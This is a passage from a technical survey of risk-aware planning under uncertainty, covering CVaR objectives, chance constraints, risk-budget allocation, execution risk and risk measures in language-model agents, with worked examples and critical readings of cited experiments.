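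Adding up the CVaR of each step's cost does not give the CVaR of the total. Suppose a machine has a hidden fault with probability 0.1. A faulty machine costs 10 in each of two steps, and a working one costs nothing. The agent learns after the first step whether the fault exists. At α = 0.1, the CVaR of the first cost is 10. The second cost is known by the time it is evaluated, so its CVaR is simply its value, 10 or 0, which averages 1. The method therefore values the plan at 11, but the total cost is 20 in the worst tenth of runs, so its CVaR is 20. An agent using this method would choose the machine over an alternative that always costs 15. Nested CVaR also gives 11 here, because it adds an average of 1 for the first step to a CVaR of 10 for the second.

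Pariente and Indelman acknowledge that the method may understate risk when costs are strongly correlated over time. This can happen only if the agent makes informative observations between the steps. Without them, the sum can overstate the risk but never understate it, because CVaR is subadditive. If the agent learned nothing between the steps, the method would count 10 twice and get the correct 20. If a new, independent fault could occur at each step, the method would still give 20, but the CVaR of the total would be only 11.

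The experiments covered four problems. Each planner ran 500 episodes with 200 particles, 4 seconds per step and α = 0.1. In the pushing task, an agent has to move an object past an obstacle, and in PacMan it has to avoid ghosts. The table shows the average number of dangerous encounters per episode.

| Problem and base planner | Original | Nested CVaR | CVaR of immediate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightDark, PFT-DPW | 2.16 | 0.97 | 0.61 |
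| LightDark, POMCPOW | 2.28 | 0.31 | 0.45 |
| Pushing, PFT-DPW | 2.83 | 3.60 | 1.78 |
| Pushing, POMCPOW | 2.79 | 2.18 | 1.66 |
| Continuous LaserTag, PFT-DPW | 2.38 | 1.59 | 0.14 |
| Continuous LaserTag, POMCPOW | 4.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| PacMan, PFT-DPW | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| PacMan, POMCPOW | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.57 |

These counts are more informative than the January scores. The immediate-cost planners had fewer encounters than the originals in all eight comparisons, while nested CVaR reduced them in every comparison with POMCPOW but in only half of those with PFT-DPW. In the pushing task, however, the safer immediate-cost planners reached the goal in only 27% and 33% of episodes, compared with 68% and 64% for the originals. ICVaR-POMCPOW reached it in 71% and still had fewer collisions than ordinary POMCPOW.

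Some of the gaps in performance probably reflect the experimental set-up. The researchers tuned every planner to minimise the sum of the immediate CVaRs, which is the new method's objective. In LightDark, ordinary POMCPOW had an average cost of 104, against 23 for its immediate-cost version. Ordinary POMCPOW minimises average cost, so it should not do so much worse on that measure, and weak search or unsuitable tuning must account for part of the difference.

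The paper also says that the immediate-cost planners had the best CVaR of the total cost in every problem, but its figures support this only for the pushing task. ICVaR-POMCPOW had the lowest value in the other three problems, with a clear lead in LightDark (77 against 86) and near ties in the other two.

### Faster evaluation with a simpler sensor model

Updating particles can be slow if the observation model is complicated, because the planner has to evaluate it for every particle at every simulated step. In their February 2026 paper, Pariente and Indelman replace the full observation model during planning with one that is faster to evaluate, and calculate how far the resulting CVaR could be from the correct value. Their objective here is the static CVaR of the total cost, although they still average each step's cost over the belief first.

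Let X be the total cost under the original model and Y the total under the cheap one. Suppose that the probabilities of staying below any given cost differ by at most ε between the two, and that neither total can exceed m. If ε < α and α + ε ≤ 1, then

CVaR(X; α) ≤ (1 − ε/α) · CVaR(Y; α − ε) + (ε/α) · m

CVaR(X; α) ≥ (1 + ε/α) · CVaR(Y; α + ε) − (ε/α) · CVaR(Y; ε)

Suppose the simplified model gives the short route its usual 4% chance of a blockage, with ε = 0.02, α = 0.1 and m = 100. The upper bound is 0.8 × 55 + 0.2 × 100 = 64 minutes, and the lower bound is 1.2 × 40 − 0.2 × 100 = 28 minutes. These are the CVaRs for blockage probabilities of 0.06 and 0.02. Since the lower bound exceeds the detour's 15 minutes, the robot can discard the short route without running the original model. If the bounds of two actions overlap, the robot cannot use them to discard either action.

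The method estimates ε before the mission by comparing the two observation models at a sample of states. During planning, the agent reweights these differences according to the states it expects to reach and adds them up over the horizon. Long horizons can therefore make the bounds too wide to be useful. The method saves time only if simulating the next state is faster than using the original observation model.

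With n simulated runs, the agent has to add a margin of √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) to ε. For 1,000 runs and δ = 0.05, the margin is about 0.039, which is more than a third of α when α = 0.1. If ε plus the margin is still below α, and the agent knows the true limits on the total cost, each bound holds with probability at least 95%.

In the experiments, a single normal distribution replaced a mixture of several. This made evaluating fixed sequences of actions 20.9 times faster in LightDark, 8.9 times in LaserTag and 7.6 times in the pushing task. Evaluating a policy taken from a trained neural network was about five times faster. In each problem the bounds separated a safe path from a dangerous one, but the researchers had chosen these paths by hand to differ in risk. Choices between paths of similar risk, where accurate bounds matter most, would be a harder test.

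The LaserTag result also has a weak guarantee. The estimated ε was at least 0.52, above the α of 0.5, so the upper bound was the highest total cost among the simulated runs. At that level of mismatch, the theorem's guaranteed probability that each bound holds is below 46%.

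## Limits on the probability of failure

A planner with a chance constraint minimises the average cost while keeping the probability of failure within a limit. Moss, Jamgochian and colleagues (2024) argue in *ConstrainedZero* that designers then don't have to balance a penalty for failure against the other costs, and that industries such as aviation already state their requirements as failure probabilities. The limit is difficult to apply because it covers the whole mission, while the planner chooses one action at a time.

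### Dividing the limit among the steps

Suppose the delivery robot has ten steps to complete and may collide with probability at most 5%. This 5% is the mission's risk budget. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate probabilities, a rule known as the union bound. If step k has its own limit δₖ, the plan therefore meets the mission limit whenever

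δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δ₁₀ ≤ 0.05

Dividing a 5% limit equally among ten steps allows each step a 0.5% probability of collision. If collisions at different steps are independent, the true probability of failure is 1 − 0.995¹⁰ ≈ 4.9%, so the union bound of 5% is nearly exact. The bound is much looser when failures are strongly correlated. If a badly calibrated sensor makes the robot fail at all ten steps or at none, the true probability is 0.5%, a tenth of the limit.

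For a robot that moves continuously, each share becomes a distance from the wall. If the position error follows a normal (Gaussian) distribution with standard deviation σ, the robot crosses the wall with probability at most δ when its intended path stays this far away:

margin = σ · Φ⁻¹(1 − δ)

Φ⁻¹(1 − δ) is the number of standard deviations that a normal error exceeds with probability δ. With σ = 0.2 m, a 5% limit requires a margin of 0.33 m and a 0.5% limit requires 0.52 m. This step, called constraint tightening, replaces the random problem with a deterministic one in which the walls are moved inward by the margin. The margins depend heavily on the assumption that the error is normal. An error with the same mean and standard deviation but a different shape could exceed 0.52 m up to 13% of the time.

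Equal shares are rarely the best choice. Ayton and Levine (2016), in an MIT course text called *Iterative Risk Allocation*, use the example of a racing car on a walled track. On a straight, the car has no reason to go near the walls, so it hardly uses its allowance. At a bend, a smaller margin would let it cut the corner. Ono and Williams (2008), in a paper with the same main title, move the unused allowance to where it helps:

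1. Give every step an equal share and compute the best plan with the resulting margins.
2. Where the plan stays clear of its margin, the real probability of a collision is below the share. Lower the share part of the way towards that probability.
3. Divide the allowance this frees among the steps where the plan runs right along its margin, so that their margins shrink.
4. Compute a new plan, and repeat until the cost stops falling.

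The cost can never rise from one round to the next, because the old plan remains valid when unused shares shrink, and narrower margins elsewhere only add options. If only one of the robot's ten steps passes close to a wall, that step can receive almost the whole 5%, which reduces its margin from 0.52 m to nearly 0.33 m.

Ono and Williams compared their method with two earlier ones on 237 random ten-step problems with a 5% limit on the probability of failure. The first, particle control, optimises the plan against sampled disturbances. The second, ellipsoidal relaxation, uses a much cruder bound on the errors.

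| Method | Average cost | Computing time (seconds) | Actual probability of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative risk allocation | 0.091 | 0.33 | 3.8% |
| Particle control | 0.096 | 212 | 2.8% |
| Ellipsoidal relaxation | 0.350 | 0.05 | below 0.001% |

In the last row, the overly strict bound produced plans that almost never failed but cost nearly four times as much. Iterative risk allocation is not guaranteed to find the best division of risk among the steps, because it stops once the plan reaches its margin at every step, even if a different division would lower the cost. In the tests, its plans cost at most 0.01 more than those from slower general-purpose methods.

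### Execution risk and pruning

These shares belong to a single sequence of controls, fixed in advance. When the agent will choose later actions in response to what it observes, a planner can instead compute the failure probability of the whole policy. The execution risk er(s) is the probability that a run fails at state s or at any later point. *Dual Formulation for Chance Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path* (2023) derives it from the probability of survival. A run survives from s if it survives the present step and then everything after it:

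1 − er(s) = (1 − r(s)) · Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, a) · (1 − er(s′))

Here r(s) is the probability of failing at s itself, and a is the action the policy takes there. Because the transition probabilities add up to one, this rearranges to

er(s) = r(s) + (1 − r(s)) · Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, a) · er(s′)

The result is exact, so none of the allowance is lost to the union bound.

Santana, Thiebaux and Williams (2016) extended execution risk to hidden states with RAO*, an algorithm that searches forward through a tree of beliefs. Each belief after the first must cover only the runs that have survived. Suppose a robot has a hidden fault with probability 0.2, and the fault makes it fail at every step. Its risk over two steps is 0.2, because a robot that survives the first step has no fault. If the second belief still included the failed runs, the formula would give 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.36.

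RAO* saves time by discarding actions that are certain to exceed the limit. To identify them, it uses a lower bound on the execution risk of each branch. Suppose the limit is 5% and an action fails immediately with probability 2%. The rest of the plan may then fail with probability x, where 0.02 + 0.98x ≤ 0.05, so x can be at most 3.1%. After the action, the robot will find either a dry floor (probability 0.9), where its risk is at least 1%, or a wet one (probability 0.1), where its risk is at least 25%. The average risk is therefore at least 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 3.4%, which is more than 3.1%. No later choice can bring the action within the limit, so the search drops it and everything below it.

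An action that passes this test may still break the limit, because the true risks can be higher than the lower bounds. Zhitnikov and Indelman point out that the planner must therefore check every remaining action again. *Expectation Optimization with Probabilistic Guarantees in POMDPs with Discounted-sum Objectives* (2018) concludes that if RAO* stops early to meet a deadline, its current plan can be much riskier than the risk it has computed, because it still uses optimistic bounds for the unexplored parts of the tree.

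Sources also disagree about whether RAO* finds the best policy. Santana and colleagues describe its policies as optimal, while *Risk-Aware Reasoning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) says that it does not always return optimal solutions and gives no bound on the shortfall. One possible reason is that all branches share the same risk budget, so a planner that picks the best permitted action in each branch separately may use the budget where it saves little time.

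Even the best deterministic policy can perform worse on average than a random one. Under a 2% limit, a deterministic policy must send the delivery robot on the 15-minute detour, because the short route fails 4% of the time. If the robot tosses a coin to choose between the routes, it fails 2% of the time and averages 14.3 minutes. However, this policy meets the limit only when the risk is measured before the toss, since the robot's probability of failure is 4% once the coin has selected the short route.

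### Updating the budget during execution

The same arithmetic applies while the agent acts. A mission with a 5% limit that has survived a step with a 2% risk has

(0.05 − 0.02) / 0.98 ≈ 0.031

left for everything that follows. The division is there because the later steps take place in only 98% of runs. After a second 2% step, 1.1% remains. *Vulcan* (2018), a tree search for MDPs with chance constraints, also divides by the probability of having survived.

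An agent that plans with a fresh 5% limit each time, ignoring the risk it has already taken, can fail far more often than its designers intended. If it uses the full 5% at each of ten independent steps, it fails with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%. As with static CVaR, the agent has to carry a number from one planning round to the next, in this case the probability of failure it is still allowed.

Because survival probabilities multiply, their logarithms add, so a limit on the probability of failure can be treated as a budget from which each step's risk is subtracted. Measured as −ln(1 − p), where p is the probability of failure, a 5% limit is 0.051. A step with a 2% risk uses 0.020 and leaves 0.031, which converts back to 3.1%. *Dijkstra as an Oracle for Online Stochastic Shortest Path Navigation* (Arief, Akarma and Irfan, 2026) uses the same logarithm to add contact risk to Dijkstra's algorithm,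 the standard method for finding shortest paths. The weight of each move is its usual weight plus λ · (−ln(1 − p)), where p is now the estimated chance of hitting something. The robot raises λ after a run with a contact and lowers it slightly after a run without one.

They tested it in a simulated warehouse where the robot can drive through an area with human workers or go around it. As the limit fell from 30% to 2%, the average contact rate fell from 26.8% to 1.1% and the average cost rose from 22.4 to 34.0. But the robot met the limit only on average over many runs, and at intermediate limits it exceeded the limit on some test maps. At limits of 20% and 10%, it also had a lower cost than the best fixed policy within the limit, 25.5 compared with 29.4, because it alternated between a risky route and a safe one, like the robot with the coin. That may be acceptable to a warehouse owner who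 counts accidents per year, but not to a worker who is there on a day when the robot takes the risky route.

### Averages that hide a dangerous observation

In the wet-floor example, suppose the risk on a wet floor is 15% instead of 25%. The action's total risk is then about 4.4%, which meets the 5% limit even though the robot plans to accept a 15% risk whenever the floor turns out to be wet. Zhitnikov and Indelman object that chance constraints allow this because they average over the observations the agent might receive. They say RAO* partly corrects the problem by enforcing the limit again from every later belief where the run can continue.

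Their own constraint has two parameters, so that designers can limit separately how bad a belief may be and how often the agent may end up in a worse one:

P( every future belief has P(safe) ≥ δ ) ≥ 1 − ε

The outer probability covers the observations, and the inner one covers the states that remain hidden. Suppose 10% of observations reveal a wet floor and lead to a belief in which the robot is safe with probability 0.85. With δ = 0.95 and ε = 0.05, the planner rejects the action, because only 5% of observations may lead to a belief with a safety probability below 0.95. With ε = 0.1, it accepts the action. At ε = 0, the constraint comes very close to an ordinary chance constraint.

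This form also lets the planner decide early. If it samples 20 equally likely sequences of observations and ε = 0.1, it can reject an action after finding three unsafe sequences or accept it after finding 18 safe ones. In simulations, Zhitnikov and Indelman's algorithms were faster than a chance-constrained planner and avoided collisions equally well.

However, the constraint does not limit the risk of the whole mission, because it applies δ to each belief separately. Ten steps that are each 95% safe satisfy it even at ε = 0, although together they can fail 40% of the time. To limit the mission's risk, designers would have to choose a much stricter δ. *Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning* (2024) continues this line of work with a search that provably converges and can be stopped at any time. Its premise is that earlier online methods of the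 second kind did not behave reliably and safely enough.

### Learning to predict failure

Estimating execution risk takes many long simulations, especially if failures tend to come late in a mission. ConstrainedZero trains a neural network to predict this risk. The network takes a summary of the belief and returns the expected reward, the actions worth trying and the probability of a later failure. It learns from simulated missions, in which each belief is labeled by whether a failure occurred in the rest of the run.

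During the mission, a tree search combines the immediate failure probability p with the network's prediction p′ for the next belief:

p + κ(1 − p)p′

Here κ is a discount that can reduce the influence of later failures. With κ = 1 this looks like the execution-risk formula, but Moss and colleagues derive it by assuming that failing now and failing later are independent. For the robot with the hidden fault, that assumption overestimates the probability of failure, giving 36% instead of 20%. It can also underestimate it. If one mine lies under one of two squares and the robot must cross both, failure is certain, but the formula gives 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 75%. A κ below 1 lowers the estimate further.

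Moss and colleagues tested the planner on localisation, aircraft collision avoidance and underground carbon dioxide storage. They report that it reached a target level of safety without tuning penalties against rewards. Several later planners work with continuous motion and measure how serious a violation is, as well as how likely.

### CVaR as a substitute for the probability

Chance constraints make optimisation difficult because the permitted plans may not form a connected set. Suppose a robot can park anywhere along a one-metre strip. With probability 4% a pallet covers the left three quarters of the strip, and with another 4% a pallet covers the right three quarters. The robot therefore hits a pallet with probability 4% at either end and 8% in the middle. A 5% limit permits both ends but not the middle, so a search that improves its plan in small steps cannot get from one end to the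 other. The probability is also constant over stretches of the strip, so small steps there don't reveal which direction lowers the risk.

Many controllers therefore limit the CVaR of the violation instead. Let Y be the distance by which the robot goes past a wall, with a negative value when it stays clear. The substitute for P(Y > 0) ≤ α is

CVaR(Y; α) ≤ 0

Because CVaR is never smaller than VaR at the same level, a plan that meets this limit also meets the chance constraint. CVaR is also convex because it is positively homogeneous and subadditive. This means that the CVaR of a weighted average of two violations is never more than the same weighted average of their CVaRs. If the robot's motion is linear and it must stay between straight walls, the permitted plans form a connected region without gaps. Going around an obstacle remains a nonconvex problem even with CVaR.

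For a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.2 m, a limit on CVaR at the 5% level requires a margin of 0.41 m, compared with 0.33 m for a 5% limit on the probability of crossing the wall. With the larger margin, the robot crosses the wall 2% of the time. In the pallet example, a CVaR limit rules out both ends of the strip as well as the middle, because a 4% chance of standing deep inside a pallet makes up most of the worst 5% of outcomes.

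Receding-horizon controllers, or model predictive controllers, often use this substitute. At each step, they compute a short sequence of controls and apply only the first. Sampling-based versions simulate many candidate sequences, each under many random disturbances, and estimate the CVaR from the worst violation in each rollout. With 16 rollouts, the share that collide can change only in steps of about 6 percentage points, while the CVaR also depends on how close the robot came to a collision.

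Sharma and Singh (2025), in *Trajectory Optimization Under Stochastic Dynamics Leveraging Maximum Mean Discrepancy*, reduce the computation needed to check many rollouts for collisions. Their controller selects a small weighted subset that represents the full set as closely as possible, for example about 20 rollouts out of 400, and checks only those. It then scores a plan by how far its distribution of violations is from one in which the violation is always zero. They found that with few samples this led to safer driving than a CVaR estimate.

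### A robot arm and a narrow slot

Enwerem, Baras and Belta (2026), in *Risk-Constrained Belief-Space Optimization for Safe Control under Latent Uncertainty*, apply a CVaR limit to a simulated robot arm that puts a box into a partly filled bookcase. The slot leaves 8.75 mm on each side of the box, but the camera's estimate of the slot's position has a standard deviation of 12 mm. The controller represents this uncertainty with 16 particles. At every step it simulates 64 candidate movements, each against all 16 possible slots, over the next 0.6 seconds. A candidate's score is

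mean cost + 0.5 · CVaR(cost) + 250 · (CVaR(violation))⁺

The violation combines too little clearance with too much force. The controller then averages the candidates, giving more weight to those with lower scores, and carries out the first 50 milliseconds of the result.

| | α = 0.5 | α = 0.1 | α = 0.05 | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful insertions | 55% | 73% | 82% | 50% |
| Trials with outside contact | 27% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

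The more cautious settings succeeded more often here, because an arm that hits the bookcase has to back out. But each setting had only 11 trials, and the success rates correspond to six, eight and nine insertions, which are too close to show a reliable difference. The contact counts are somewhat stronger evidence, with none in 22 cautious trials compared with three in 11. The baseline's 50% cannot come from 11 trials, so it must have had a different number. Enwerem and colleagues call this baseline chance-constrained, but it checks the safety margin only at the slot's average estimated position and does not limit any probability.

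The paper proves that a plan within the CVaR limit is safe with probability at least 1 − α, and that T successive plans are all safe with probability at least 1 − Tα. At α = 0.1, the second bound falls to zero after ten plans, which is half a second of movement. Enwerem and colleagues acknowledge that neither guarantee covers the controller they tested, because it replaces the limit with a penalty and estimates CVaR from samples. At α = 0.05, the worst 5% of 16 particles is a single particle. Even in the cautious settings, the smallest recorded clearance was −23.4 mm, a violation by the paper's definition, although the simulator registered no contact. Each step took about 1.2 seconds to compute, 24 times the limit for real-time use.

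### When no plan meets the limit

A planner may report that no plan exists when a different division of the risk budget would allow one. Suppose the centre of the delivery robot has 0.8 m of room in a doorway. With a limit of 0.5% for each wall, the robot needs 0.52 m on each side and cannot pass. If each side of the doorway may use 2.4%, the margins shrink to 0.40 m and the robot just fits, with 0.2% left for the rest of the mission. Iterative risk allocation would not find this plan, because it must start from a workable plan with equal shares.

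In other cases the agent really cannot meet the limit, for instance because it has already used most of its budget. A delivery robot can often stop and wait, but a car at full speed or an aircraft has to do something. ConstrainedZero keeps a separate threshold for each belief and adjusts it during the search, so that too strict a limit does not leave the agent with no permitted action. The penalty in Enwerem and colleagues' controller has a similar effect. Both agents keep acting, but their designers can no longer rely on the original limit.

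*Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) specifies which rules a planner should give up first. A rulebook is a list of rules, some more important than others. Each rule has its own risk measure ρ and threshold γ, and a plan violates it by max{ρ − γ, 0}. One plan is better than another if it violates a more important rule less, regardless of how the two compare on less important rules. A chance constraint is the special case with two levels, with safety first and average cost second.

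In Wongpiromsarn's example, a car travels at 15 m/s towards pedestrians on a pavement 25 m ahead. Slowing down makes some of them think the car is giving way, so the probability that someone steps out depends on what the car does. The harm is the square of the car's speed on impact.

| Manoeuvre | Chance that someone steps out | Harm if someone does | Mean harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 0.1% | 225 | 0.225 |
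| Brake gently | 1% | 175 | 1.75 |
| Brake hard | 2% | 0 | 0 |
| Move over by 1 m | 0.1% | 0 | 0 |

If the rules allow a 0.1% chance of a collision, the car keeps its speed, because doing so breaks no other rule. If the limit is stricter, the car moves over, provided the lane-keeping rule allows a deviation of one metre. Otherwise, it brakes hard.

Now suppose ice rules out hard braking and oncoming traffic rules out moving over. The remaining options are gentle braking and keeping speed, and neither meets the strict limit. A rulebook that uses the worst case ranks gentle braking first, because its worst case is 175, compared with 225 for keeping speed. A rulebook that uses the mean ranks keeping speed first, and an agent that minimises the probability of a collision would also keep speed. The choice of risk measure therefore still matters when every option is too risky. The probabilities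 in this example are invented. The existing algorithms that search for a plan under a rulebook work only with means and with costs that add up over time. With other risk measures, the method can rank candidate plans but needs another planner to produce them.

### Failure limits on real missions

Space missions have used limits on the probability of failure, but with people making the decisions. According to Ono and colleagues, ground operators for the Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity decided whether to correct each spacecraft's course before it entered the atmosphere by checking whether the probability of a safe landing was above a threshold. The threshold was 91% for Spirit and 96% for Opportunity, which allowed a probability of failure of up to 9% and 4%, respectively.

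Software that enforces such a limit while a rover drives is at an earlier stage. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) has been developing a planner that must complete a task, such as finishing scientific work before the battery runs down, with at least a stated probability. The 2025 project summary lists a robot demonstration in JPL's Mars Yard, an outdoor test area, as future work.

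## Agents built on language models

A language model generates text piece by piece, drawing each piece from a probability distribution that depends on the text so far. Developers turn it into an agent by giving it a task, a set of tools and a record of what has happened. The agent first writes a plan in words. It then repeatedly reasons about the next step, takes an action (such as a web search or a command to a robot arm) and reads the result.

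The agent usually follows the first plan the model writes, though some agents generate several plans and have a model score them. The probabilities in this process are for words, so they don't measure how likely an action is to fail or how bad the failure would be. A risk measure needs both.

### What "risk-aware" can mean

Papers on these agents use "risk-aware" for planners that compute a risk measure, for agents that judge whether an action is dangerous, and for systems that enforce fixed rules. The earlier sections use the term only for planners that compute a risk measure from a distribution of outcomes.

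On the delivery errand, a planner that uses CVaR at α = 0.1 takes the detour, because the detour's CVaR is 15 minutes and the short route's is 46. If the probability of a blockage drops from 4% to 0.4%, the short route's CVaR falls to 13.6 minutes and the planner takes the short route instead. A fixed rule against routes that might be blocked would still forbid the short route. A language model might call it risky in both cases or in neither, because nothing ties the model's answer to the change in probability.

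Huang, Pan and Ye (2025), in *Graphormer-Guided Task Planning*, trained a neural network to pick out hazardous pairs, such as a baby and a kettle, in simulated homes. A language model first rated the danger of such pairs as 0.25, 0.5 or 1. The researchers then divided each rating by the distance between the two to get a danger score. These scores are not probabilities, since a pair with the top rating scores at least 2 when half a metre apart.

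The network found 91% of the hazardous pairs, but only 29% of the pairs it flagged were hazardous. On a cooking task, an agent that used the network dealt with the hazard in 95% of cases, compared with 40% for an agent with hand-written rules and 0% for an agent that was simply told to consider safety. Since the labels came from a language model's ratings, the detection figures measure agreement with those ratings rather than with a record of accidents.

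### Choosing a sequence of agents by its tail risk

*Risk-Sensitive Agent Compositions* (Shabadi and Alur, 2025) applies a risk measure to systems that divide a task among several agents. It represents the options as a graph without loops, in which each edge is an agent and each path from start to finish is a sequence of agents that can do the whole task. In one of their examples, an agent fetches literacy statistics from either UNESCO or the World Bank, and another agent writes a program to plot them.

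Each agent has a loss, such as a score for how much information it invented. The loss of a sequence is the largest loss of any agent in it, because the designers want every agent to stay within bounds. The aim is to find the sequence whose loss has the lowest VaR at level α.

The number of paths can grow exponentially with the size of the graph, so checking each one can take too long. Shabadi and Alur instead divide α among the agents, much as a planner divides a mission's risk budget among its steps. If R₁, …, Rₘ are the agents' losses and the shares α₁, …, αₘ add up to α, the union bound gives

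VaR(max(R₁, …, Rₘ); α) ≤ max { VaR(R₁; α₁), …, VaR(Rₘ; αₘ) }

Suppose a data-fetching agent invents five facts in 2% of runs, a plotting agent invents five in 8%, and neither invents any in its other runs. If α = 0.1 is split into equal shares of 0.05, the plotting agent has a VaR of 5, so the bound is 5. The bound drops to zero with shares of 0.02 for the fetching agent and 0.08 for the plotting agent, because both VaRs are then zero.

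Their algorithm, BucketedVaR, searches for the path and the shares together:

1. Divide α into d equal parts, and work through the points of the graph from the start, so that every point comes after those that lead to it.
2. For each point and each amount of budget, consider every agent that leads there and every way of splitting the budget between that agent and the path before it.
3. Run the agent on n sampled inputs and estimate the VaR of its loss at its share. The value of the option is this VaR or the value of the path so far, whichever is larger.
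4. Keep the option with the lowest value, and use the agent's outputs as the inputs for the next agent.

The running time grows in proportion to n(d + 1)²|V|², where |V| is the number of points in the graph.

The guarantee allows for sampling error. With probability at least 1 − δ, the returned value is no lower than the chosen sequence's true VaR at level α + γ, where

γ = |V| · √( ln( 2(d + 1)²|V|² / δ ) / (2n) )

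In one test, each sequence has eight agents, so the graph has at least nine points. With 10,000 samples, d = 100 and δ = 0.05, γ is at least 0.26. At α = 0.1, the theorem then guarantees at best that about 64% of runs stay within the returned value, instead of the intended 90%. Lowering γ to 0.01 would take about seven million samples.

Another theorem limits how much the union bound can overstate the risk. If the losses are independent, with enough samples and a fine enough division of α, the returned value is at most the best sequence's VaR at level α − α²/2. At α = 0.1 that level is 0.095, so the overstatement is very small.

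Shabadi and Alur estimate CVaR by averaging the VaRs that the algorithm finds at levels α/d, 2α/d and so on up to α. This average tends to underestimate CVaR. For the delivery robot's short route at α = 0.1, the estimate is 37 minutes instead of 46 with d = 10, and 45.1 with d = 100. The average can also combine VaRs from different sequences, because the sequence with the lowest VaR at one level may not have the lowest at another.

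In simulated navigation, manipulation and box-carrying tasks, BucketedVaR found the same sequence as an exhaustive search every time, and its estimates were within a couple of percentage points of the intended quantile. In the eight-agent task, it gave one agent 23% of the budget and another none. In artificial tests, the estimates remained reasonable when losses had correlations of up to 0.5, but failed when losses were perfectly correlated. Agents that run on the same language model may well make the same mistakes, so this limit could matter in practice.

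The agents in these tests were controllers trained by reinforcement learning, not language models, and a program could compute their losses. Shabadi and Alur acknowledge that with a language model, another model or a person may have to score the loss, which can be expensive and noisy. The algorithm also fixes the whole sequence before anything runs. An agent that reran it partway through would have to carry over the unused part of α, as a planner with a chance constraint does.

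### Criticising a plan before acting on it

In *PreFlect*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) have an agent criticise its plan before it acts, which they call prospective reflection. Earlier agents mostly reflected after a failure, which is too late if the agent has already deleted an important file.

To prepare, they ran an agent three times on each task in a question-answering set and kept the tasks where it succeeded on some attempts and failed on others. A language model compared the attempts and listed the planning mistakes that separated the failures from the successes. Merging and manual editing reduced the list to three types: failing to check an answer against every condition in the task, choosing an unsuitable tool, and reading sources superficially. During a new task, the agent checks its plan against this list and rewrites the plan if it finds a match. If the plan stalls during execution,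 the agent writes a new one and checks that too.

On 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, PreFlect with GPT-4.1 raised the underlying agent's score from 46.1% to 58.2% and its cost by 18%. Two methods that reflect after acting each scored 49.7%. PreFlect scored 50.3% without the list of mistakes and 51.5% without replanning, so most of the gain depended on both. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, PreFlect raised the agent's score from 50.3% to 59.4%.

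PreFlect's check is a verbal judgement that uses neither probabilities nor costs. It flagged 74% of the plans it examined, and designers have no parameter like α to make it stricter or more lenient. GAIA records only whether the final answer is right, so the results show better planning but not whether PreFlect prevents irreversible mistakes.

### A language model and a probabilistic planner

In *Anticipate, Adapt, Act* (Dash, Kaura and colleagues, 2026), a probabilistic planner chooses the actions of a simulated robot that helps a person in a kitchen. The person may drop things or fail to finish a step. A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, predicts which tasks the person will want next. The planner treats the current task and the next predicted one as a joint goal and uses tree search to look for the actions with the highest expected reward. The robot earns extra reward for picking up fragile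 objects itself or for putting a mop where the person might drop something fragile.

The planner's initial probabilities come from ten simulated trials of each task, and later trials refine them. When making toast, the person reaches the kitchen with probability 0.8, then picks up the bread with probability 0.625 and puts it in the toaster with probability 0.6. These figures match counts of 8 out of 10, 5 out of 8 and 3 out of 5. If those were the counts, the last estimate is based on only five observations, and the true probability could be anywhere between about 0.15 and 0.95. Ten trials will also usually miss a rare accident.

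The researchers compared the hybrid with the language model alone and the planner alone on five pairs of tasks with 30 runs each. They gave the robot more time in the runs used to count failures.

| | Language model alone | Planner alone | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 20% | 57% | 84% |
| Failures in 150 runs | 97 | 61 | 53 |
| Failures the robot recovered from | 24 | 2 | 41 |

The hybrid had slightly fewer failures than the planner alone, but the difference is well within what chance could produce. The hybrid was clearly better at recovery, because the robot had prepared for failures that it did not prevent.

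This planner is risk-neutral because it maximises an average, and its caution comes entirely from the rewards. When Dash and colleagues increased the weight on preventing and recovering from failures, failures fell at first and then rose. Killough and colleagues found a similar limit to caution in their bridge-crossing robots.

### Imagined consequences and calibration

Several agents from 2026 simulate their actions before taking them, often with a language model as the simulator. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, describes one such agent, WAC, which operates websites. WAC simulates the result of each candidate action, and a judge model gives each action a confidence score. If every score is below a threshold, the agent proposes new actions. On a benchmark of web tasks, this worked better than only ranking the candidates.

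Such a threshold controls the probability of failure only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the actions with a score of 90% succeed. Evidence of calibration is hard to find for these agents. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) compares a model's predictions with what happened in the environment, and reports that training raised the share of correct predictions from 69.9% to 78.3%. This share measures accuracy, and a model can be right 78% of the time while being equally confident in its correct and incorrect predictions. At this accuracy, ten predictions in a row would all be right only about 9% of the time if the errors were independent.

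*DreamGuard* (2026) uses a learned model to predict the state that would follow an action and to score its danger, then allows, holds or blocks the action. A well-chosen cut-off does not turn these danger scores into probabilities, although the paper calls its intervention rule calibrated.

Simulators also tend to be too optimistic about the action the agent finally chooses. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) tests this in Diplomacy, a board game where players move simultaneously, and reports that plans looked more successful in a language model's simulation than in the real game when the model did not know the other players' moves. As the agent considered more candidates, the predicted gain from the best one grew, but the actual gain did not. Picking the best forecast favours options whose forecasts are too high, and a longer list of candidates contains more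 of them.

*Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (2026) warns that an agent that trusts optimistic simulations may take actions whose preconditions do not hold. It also finds that much of the benefit of imagining outcomes comes from restating what the agent already knows, and that a written reminder could provide part of this benefit with less computation.

Some recent work uses CVaR, but not for lookahead by a language model. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (2026) includes a comparison planner that computes CVaR over eight futures from a learned model of the environment. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) applies CVaR during training so that users can later choose a risk level for a single model, but it leaves open how they should choose α.

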